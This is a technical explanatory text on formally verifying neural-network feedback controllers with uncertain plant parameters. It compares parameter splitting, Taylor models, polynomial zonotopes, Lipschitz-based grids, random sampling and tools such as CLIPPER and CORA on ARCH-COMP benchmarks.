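The last row uses x(1) = b. Since ReLU(b − 1) is at least b − 1, the second position, x(2), is at most 6b − 4b² for every b in the range. This bound is largest at b = 0.75, where it equals 2.25. Splitting the range at b = 1 lowers the bound to 2, because x(2) is 2b on the left and 6b − 4b² on the right, and neither exceeds 2 on its side. With this enclosure, the program can prove the limit of exactly 2, on which interval arithmetic never finishes.

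Splitting limits the error introduced when an enclosure does not preserve the link. On a cell of width w, the parameter can then vary by at most w. For the family A(λ), each of the 72 functions proves stability even if λ jumps arbitrarily within that function's cell.

Splitting works only if each cell keeps its own range of parameters for the whole run. Everett and colleagues preserve these ranges by splitting the initial set once, following each piece separately to the horizon and taking the union of the results. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) instead divides the state space at every time step, starting from the smallest box around the current set. Finer pieces give better bounds on the network at that step, but if b is one of the states, the new box again pairs every position with every gain. In the ReLU loop, the bound on x(2)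 would stay at 2.5 or more no matter how many pieces the second step used.

### Intervals, Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

An enclosure preserves the link if it stores each state as a function of the parameter instead of a range. On the cell from 1 to 1.5, write b = 1.25 + 0.25α, with α between −1 and 1. The first position is the same expression, and the second is

x(2) = 1.25 − α − 0.25α².

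A Taylor model stores such a polynomial together with an interval that contains everything the polynomial leaves out. The parameter remains a variable of the polynomial from step to step, so the model still records which state belongs to which θ. However, the degree can rise at every step, and tools keep only terms up to a chosen degree. If the tool in this example kept only the term in α, it would replace −0.25α² with the interval from −0.25 to 0, and the bound would rise from 2 to 2.25. Discarding a term also loses the part of the link between state and θ that the term held. Neurons add error too. Kochdumper and colleagues describe tools that send Taylor models through sigmoid and tanh networks by expanding each neuron as a Taylor series. A ReLU neuron has no such expansion at its kink.

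A polynomial zonotope uses the same kind of polynomial but stores the leftover errors differently. Every point in it is a centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by a product of factors between −1 and 1. Some factors, called dependent, can appear in several terms, and these preserve the links. Each independent factor multiplies only one vector and usually represents an error. That vector can point in any direction, so an error term can record that two states deviate together, which a separate interval for each state cannot do.

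Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, keep a parameter constant without adding a state. Every dependent factor has an identifying number, and the uncertain plant matrix and the set of states share these numbers. When the matrix multiplies the set, factors with the same number combine, so α times α becomes α². Exact sums also combine factors with the same number, so if s lies between −1 and 1, the exact sum of s and −s is 0. Treating s and −s as unrelated would give the range from −2 to 2.

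For a parameter that varies over time, Huang and colleagues deliberately remove the link by assigning new numbers before each multiplication. They do the same for external inputs, which may change over time even when the plant's parameters are constant. Their plants are linear and have no neural network. After each step, the algorithm also replaces the sets with simpler enclosing sets to stop them from growing too large, and this can remove some links.

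With a neural controller, the link also has to survive the network. The quadratic approximations that Kochdumper and colleagues use for neurons preserve it, because each neuron's output is then a polynomial in the factors of its input, plus an error. A ReLU neuron that is certainly on or certainly off needs no approximation. For the single neuron in the loop, on the whole range of b, one of their formulas gives (b − 0.5)²/2, which lies above the ReLU by at most 0.125. It follows that

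x(2) ≤ 2.5b − 2b(b − 0.5)².

The largest value of the right-hand side on the range is 2, at b = 1. An enclosure that kept all the links and found this maximum exactly would prove the limit of 2.1 without splitting.

Finding the maximum of a polynomial takes further computation, though. A quick method bounds each term separately, but for 1.25 − α − 0.25α² it gives an upper bound of 2.25, even though the polynomial is exact. The program would then have to split the cell from 1 to 1.5 once more. It can therefore use either many cells with enclosures that are quick to compute or fewer cells with enclosures that take longer.

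### From stability margins to neural loops

Control engineers were splitting parameter boxes decades before they applied the idea to neural networks. In *Exact calculation of the multiloop stability margin*, De Gaston and Safonov (1988) wanted to know how far a plant's uncertainties could grow before the loop became unstable. They started from Zadeh and Desoer's 1963 theorem that if a function is affine in each parameter separately, its values over a box lie in the convex hull of its values at the corners. The hull may be too large, but the theorem guarantees that it contains the function's values at every point in the box, including those between the corners. De Gaston and Safonov divided the box into smaller ones and took the union of their hulls, which approximates the true set of values as closely as desired.

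Balakrishnan and colleagues count this as a branch and bound algorithm, although De Gaston and Safonov did not use the term. The version by Balakrishnan and colleagues computes the minimum stability degree, which is the slowest rate at which the state of any plant in the box decays. A negative value means some plant is unstable. For each cell, the stability degree of the plant at the midpoint is an upper bound on this minimum. For the lower bound, they treat the deviation from the midpoint as a separate feedback path and check that a signal cannot grow as it travels around the loop.

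The algorithm always splits the cell with the smallest lower bound, since the minimum is most likely to be there. It discards any cell whose lower bound exceeds the best upper bound found so far. Each finite lower bound comes with a quadratic Lyapunov function that is valid for its whole cell, so the algorithm covers the parameter space with such functions, as the 72 cells did for A(λ).

The algorithm also provably stops. The cells divide a fixed volume, so after enough splits at least one is small in volume. Because the algorithm always cuts the longest edge, that cell also has short edges, and so did the parent cell it was split from. The two bounds on the parent were therefore close together. The algorithm always splits a cell whose lower bound is the lower bound for the whole box, so the overall bounds were equally close when it split the parent.

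One of their examples shows why an engineer should not stop as soon as the answer looks clear. It has two parameters, q₁ between 1 and 2 and q₂ between 0 and 0.5, which enter the matrix

A(q) = [[q₂/(1 + q₂), 2], [q₂/(1 + q₁), q₁/(1 + q₂²)]].

After 200 splits, the remaining cells suggested that the worst plant was at the vertex (2, 0). Further splitting found a worse one on an edge of the box, at about (2, 0.091). Its growth rate is 2.015, slightly above the vertex's 2, and every vertex plant is already unstable. The lower bounds proved that the vertex was not the worst case, which a picture of the remaining cells could not do. Reaching an accuracy of 0.001 took about 700 iterations.

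Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Fast Parallel Frequency Sweeping Algorithms for Robust D-Stability Margin*, extended De Gaston and Safonov's approach to plants that depend polynomially on the parameters and introduced new ways of splitting the box that still guarantee convergence. *Branch and Bound Algorithm with Applications to Robust Stability* recommends fast heuristic searches to find bad parameter values and branch and bound to certify the result for the whole box.

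Researchers who verify neural networks turned to splitting because linear bounds on neurons become looser as the set of inputs grows. According to Everett, some early methods for networks outside a feedback loop split the input set once, others used a uniform grid, and others used gradients to decide which cells to split. Complete verifiers can also split on a neuron, treating its on and off cases separately. In the one-neuron loop, splitting the range at b = 1 also separates the neuron's on and off cases at the second step.

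Everett and colleagues applied two such schemes to neural feedback loops. The first divides the initial set into a uniform grid. The second simulates random initial states and records how far the samples spread at each time step. It then repeatedly bisects the cell whose enclosure extends farthest beyond that spread. It stops refining a cell once its enclosure lies within the spread, because a tighter enclosure there would not improve the overall bounds. If the parameter were treated as an extra state, this scheme would split the parameter range too. It is designed to bound the reachable set tightly, which can take more cells than proving safety. For the limit of 2.1, a bound of 2.0625 on the cell from 1 to 1.03125 was tight enough, although no plant exceeds 2.

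## How far does splitting scale, and what can replace it?

Splitting works well for a few unknown parameters, but the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Cutting each of p parameter ranges into N equal parts gives N^p cells to check. The table uses N = 10 and 0.017 seconds per cell, which is how long the faster of Everett's two joint methods took on his small two-state plant.

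| Parameters | Vertices | Cells | Time for all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | 28 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion | 5.4 years |

His tighter method took 43 seconds per cell, and at that rate five parameters would already take 50 days. A tighter enclosure is therefore worth the extra time per cell only if it greatly reduces the number of cells.

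### Which parameter to cut

Adaptive splitting makes small cells only where the enclosure is too loose. For the one-neuron loop with gain b and the limit 2.1, adaptive bisection needed 11 cells, while a uniform split needs 20, so the reduction is modest with one parameter. With more parameters, the reduction depends on how the program chooses which parameter to split.

Suppose that loop has a second unknown parameter q, whose range also has length 1 but which does not affect the motion. Splitting q's range never tightens the enclosure.

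| Rule | Cells checked |
|---|---|
| Uniform split, 20 parts per parameter | 400 |
| Cut the widest side, b first if the sides are equal | 93 |
| Cut the parameter that affects the bound most | 11 |

The widest-side rule needs no information about the loop, but it wastes half its levels of cutting on q.

A program can estimate how much each parameter matters from the linear bounds that many tools already compute. Suppose the worst violation over a cell is at most a₀ + a₁θ₁ + … + a_pθ_p. If the cell has width wⱼ along θⱼ, the bound changes by |aⱼ|wⱼ across that width, and the program splits the cell along the parameter with the largest product. With coefficients 3 and 0.2 and widths 0.1 and 1, the products are 0.3 and 0.2, so the program splits along the first parameter even though the cell is ten times as wide along the second.

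The product is only a rough guide. A large coefficient may reflect a real effect of the parameter rather than excess in the enclosure, in which case cutting that parameter's range gains little. Akinwande and colleagues describe a more careful rule, used for neurons. It shortlists candidate cuts by such scores, computes the bounds each would give and keeps the best, so each cut takes longer to choose. A program that relies on scores should also cut the widest side from time to time, or the range of a parameter with a misleadingly low score may never shrink.

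### When it is better to split something else

Even a good rule cannot help much if the plants closest to the limit are spread across the whole box. For example, the loop x(k+1) = x(k) + π(x(k)) + s with the one-neuron controller starts at 0 and reaches x(2) = 2 − 2|s|. If s is the sum of ten unknown pushes, each between −0.05 and 0.05, interval arithmetic on a uniform grid needs 20 parts per push, or about 10 trillion cells, to prove that x(2) stays below 2.1. Adaptive splitting would save some of these, but the program would still have to make small cells around all the countless combinations of pushes that add up to nearly zero.

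Splitting on the neuron gives two cases. When s ≤ 0 the neuron is off and x(2) = 2 + 2s, and when s ≥ 0 it is on and x(2) = 2 − 2s. Over the full box of pushes, 2 + 2s still reaches 3, because the box also contains combinations with s > 0, so the program must use the condition s ≤ 0. It can add −2s, which is never negative in this case, to get the upper bound 2 + 2s − 2s = 2 for every combination of pushes. In the second case, adding 2s to 2 − 2s also gives 2.

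The verifier β-CROWN uses the same technique and searches for the best multiplier at each split neuron. For a single neuron, a well-chosen linear bound on the ReLU would prove the limit without splitting, but larger networks often need both the bounds and the splits. Because only the sum matters, an engineer could also replace the ten parameters with one.

A program can also split on an intermediate state, dividing the runs into those with x(t) ≤ γ and those with x(t) ≥ γ, regardless of which parameter values led there. This can help when many parameters affect later motion mainly through a few states.

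### CLIPPER and the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

CLIPPER, the tool by Akinwande and colleagues that encloses a curved plant between planes, represents the whole run as one graph, with a copy of the plant and the network for every time step. It can split the range of any state at any step, including the initial one, or the input range of any neuron. It computes the gradient of the bound with respect to each candidate and splits the one with the largest gradient, either at the midpoint or at the nearest line of the grid that encloses the plant.

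After splitting a state's range at some step, CLIPPER computes new enclosures for the following steps from each piece. Much of the benefit comes from this recomputation, because a plant's nonlinear terms are easier to enclose over a smaller range of states.

The 12 test instances come from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) gives the competition's neural-control results. Each instance requires the system to avoid some states, reach others, or do both. Akinwande and colleagues converted the plants to discrete time and compared CLIPPER with five other tools, of which CORA came closest to CLIPPER. The table gives times in seconds for CLIPPER and CORA.

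| Instance | States | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating arm 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Cart with rotating arm 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| Cart with rotating arm 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Single pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | inconclusive |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | inconclusive |
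| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |

In the four instances marked with an asterisk, the requirement does not hold in the discrete-time version, so the time is for computing the reachable sets. CLIPPER solved ten of the 12 instances, certifying the requirement in six and computing reachable sets for the four where it is false. CORA solved eight, and no tool solved the two that CLIPPER missed.

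CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, where the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, which fits a rotated set badly, so it has to split more often. CORA also produced the tightest final set on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER.

In a separate experiment, Akinwande and colleagues tested whether splitting intermediate states helps. They had CLIPPER produce 96 cells, once by splitting only the run's inputs and once by splitting intermediate states as well.

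| Instance | Time, inputs only | Time, with intermediate states | Reduction in final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 86 s | 108 s | 1.4 times |
| Attitude control | 2,272 s | 2,619 s | 1.7 times |

The tighter sets took 15 to 25 per cent more time. Both runs had the same number of cells, so the comparison does not show which would finish a given proof sooner.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the 12 instances. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons, but at the first pass only seven could be either on or off, and most of the excess came from the plant. Larger networks may need neuron splits. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells of the state space undecided for an emergency braking system that reads camera images. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of them and expect the rest to need splits on neurons. Their experiments took 120 GPU-hours in total.

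None of these tests included an unknown plant parameter. CLIPPER's model allows a disturbance that takes a new value at every step, but masses, lengths and other constants are fixed. An engineer could still enter a parameter as a constant state and split it, but it is only an inference that intermediate splits would help as much. CLIPPER's default mode also reduces the states to a box after every step, which would lose the link between the parameter and the other states. A slower mode carries linear bounds through the whole run, which preserves part of that link.

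### Uniform splits in the newest competition

Four tools took part in the 2026 competition, which used the same benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcomes as essentially unchanged from 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several problems. The networks are still small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

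Several tools obtained their proofs by splitting the initial set into a uniform grid. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 cells (8 × 8 × 8 × 2) and took 3,466 seconds. CORA verified the same quadrotor on the same hardware in 33 seconds by using polynomial zonotopes, which keep more of the links between the states.

Changing the controller can also reduce the number of cells needed. The two navigation problems have the same plant and requirement, but the second uses a robust network, trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach needed 640 cells and 135 seconds for the standard network, compared with 25 cells and 22 seconds for the robust one.

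The competition also fixes the plant parameters. The closest it comes to an unknown constant is in the unicycle, where an error between −0.0001 and 0.0001 affects the acceleration. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach modelled this error as a constant with an uncertain initial value. JuliaReach split the initial states into 21 boxes along one position coordinate and the heading, but did not split the range of the error.

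Some of these requirements have little margin, as the single pendulum shows. Three tools verified it with a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. But immrax, which models the network as acting continuously, found a violation, and so did Akinwande and colleagues in their discrete-time version. A small uncertainty in the pendulum's length or mass might therefore also change the verdict.

### Recent work with an uncertain plant

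*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) comes closer to branching on plant uncertainty. Its pendulum receives the control input plus an unknown error of at most 25 per cent of that input. This covers every constant gain between 0.75 and 1.25, as well as errors that change during the run. An extra variable between −1 and 1 represents the uncertainty, and the verifier α,β-CROWN checks a certificate over this variable and all states in a region, so it can split the ranges of both.

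Training the controller and certificate together gave a certified region of 8.1 rad²/s, compared with 0.80 for a method based on matrix inequalities. A single certificate has to hold for all the gains at once. It is tested over an interval instead of at two vertices, and it does not benefit from the possibility that a real plant's gain may be constant.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) splits only states, but its way of handling failures would be useful for parameters too. Its program splits only the cells it has not yet verified and searches the worst of them for a counterexample. If it finds one, it adjusts the region it is trying to certify and continues. An engineer could shrink a parameter range in the same way and end with a smaller family of plants that is provably safe, instead of only a failed verification.

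*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact checks of this kind remain hard for large state spaces and deep networks. It replaces these checks with fast bounds on the network, and trains the controller and its certificate so that the bounds are tight enough.

### A grid with a known rate of change

A grid of simulations is enough for a proof if the engineer has a Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how fast the result changes with the parameters. For x(2) in the one-neuron loop, this constant is 6, the absolute value of the slope of 6b − 4b² at b = 1.5.

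We can prove the limit of 2.1 by dividing the range from 0.5 to 1.5 into 22 equal cells and running the plant at the midpoint of each. In a cell of width w, x(2) exceeds the midpoint value by at most 3w, which is about 0.136 here. The highest midpoint value is about 1.955, so the bound over the whole range is 2.091.

With 23 cells, the proof fails because one midpoint is b = 1, where x(2) is 2 and the bound is 2.13. An engineer who does not know where the peak is can rely on 30 or more cells, because 3w is then at most the margin of 0.1.

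Zhang, Ruan and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, place the test points adaptively. Their tool, DeepNNC, searches over initial states, but a constant parameter can be one of those states. If L is a Lipschitz constant and the results at two neighbouring points a and c are g(a) and g(c), then g between them is at most

(g(a) + g(c))/2 + L(c − a)/2.

The tool next picks the interval with the highest such bound and tests the point where a line of slope L from its left end meets a line of slope −L from its right end. In the one-neuron loop, with L = 6, this proves the limit of 2.1 after 11 runs, including the two at the vertices.

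L is hard to find. The proof by Zhang and colleagues that a loop has such a constant gives a factor for each control step, and the factors multiply. At 1.5 per step, the constant after 50 steps would be above 600 million, which is too large to be useful for a grid. DeepNNC therefore estimates L by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring test points by a safety factor greater than 1.

This makes the result only as reliable as the estimate of L. In the loop with x(2) = 2 − 2|θ| and θ between −0.5 and 0.5, both vertices give 1, so the first slope is zero and so is the estimate, whatever the safety factor. Unless the program sets a minimum for L, it stops with an upper bound of 1 on x(2), although the true maximum is 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that their bounds are valid at every iteration, but the proof assumes that L is a true Lipschitz constant, and the estimate is guaranteed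 to be one only in the limit of ever denser test points.

In the DeepNNC paper's experiments, the method took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds on six benchmarks with up to four kinds of network each, while ReachNN*, an older tool based on polynomial approximations, took from 5 to 13,350 seconds. DeepNNC treats the loop as a black box, so it accepts any activation function.

The number of runs it needs still rises quickly with the number of unknown parameters. With two, each test of the first requires a complete search over the second. If a search over one parameter takes 11 runs, three parameters need 1,331 and ten need about 26 billion. Zhang and colleagues name the input dimension and the estimate of L as the two main influences on efficiency.

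### Random sampling

Random sampling does not suffer from this growth. Suppose the engineer draws n parameter values independently from a chosen distribution and every plant passes. If plants that violate the requirement had a probability of more than ε, the chance of missing them all would be below (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the probability of a violation is at most ε, it is therefore enough to take

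n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives 688 runs, regardless of the number of unknown parameters. If the initial state is uncertain, the engineer has to draw it at random too, or prove each sampled plant safe for all initial states.

Far fewer runs are enough to detect wide failures. In the one-neuron loop with the limit 1.6, 35 per cent of the gains fail, so ten random runs would miss them all only 1.3 per cent of the time. But if the failure is narrow and only one plant in 10,000 is unsafe, 688 runs have a 93 per cent chance of missing it. The formula's conclusion is still correct in that case, because 0.0001 is less than 0.01.

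The statement also depends on the distribution assumed for the parameters. A parameter polytope defines which values are possible but not how likely they are, so a uniform distribution is an extra assumption. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* notes that sampling is widely used in industry because it scales, although it gives no formal guarantee.

### Searching for failures

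An optimiser usually makes better use of simulations than random sampling does when looking for a failure, as in the clearance of DLR's solar aircraft. It moves towards parameter values with a smaller safety margin, so it can find a narrow failure that sampling would miss. If it finds nothing, there may be no failure, or it may have stopped at a local worst case, and the search gives no probability for either.

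The verification tools CORA and CROWN-Reach use such searches to avoid wasted effort. They first simulate random runs and try to prove the requirement only if none fails. If a run fails, CORA encloses it rigorously, because rounding in the simulation could have produced a false violation. In the 2026 competition, this took about seven seconds for the airplane.

Vertices are good starting points for a search for counterexamples. JuliaReach refuted the airplane's requirement with a run from the corner of the initial set where every uncertain state is at its maximum, and it refuted one double-pendulum controller from the corresponding corner. Both examples used corners of the initial set, but the same quick first test can be applied to the vertices of a parameter polytope.

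### What no method can avoid

Some of the computation is unavoidable in the worst case. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that deciding the asymptotic stability of a loop is in general NP-hard, even if its network has a single neuron. The network's size is fixed in these problems, so the difficulty has to come from the plant. The problem remains NP-hard when every plant parameter is known exactly. Checking a ReLU network without any plant is already NP-complete.

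A method that always gives the right answer will therefore probably take exponential time on some loops, however it splits. A particular loop may still be easy. For most of the competition problems, at least one tool finished in less than a minute.

### Choosing a method

The number of unknown parameters is a reasonable first guide. The boundaries below are rough and depend on how long one enclosure takes to compute and on the loop's safety margin.

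| Unknown parameters | Method to try first | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| One to three | Adaptive splitting, or a Lipschitz search if a proven constant is available | The requirement holds for every plant |
| About four to ten | Splitting by sensitivity, with splits on states and neurons and an enclosure that keeps the parameters constant | The same, if the program finishes |
| More than ten, plant affine in them | A shared certificate, in a form that avoids listing the vertices | Stability or invariance for every plant, even if the parameters change during the run |
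| More than ten, no certificate found | Random sampling together with an optimiser | A limit on the probability of failure, under the chosen distribution |

Before using any of these methods, it is worth running the vertex plants and a few interior ones, because a single failure makes the proof unnecessary. The engineer should keep a parameter in the model at its full width even if it has almost no effect, because dropping it would limit the proof to one of its values. A sensitivity rule will rarely split such a parameter.
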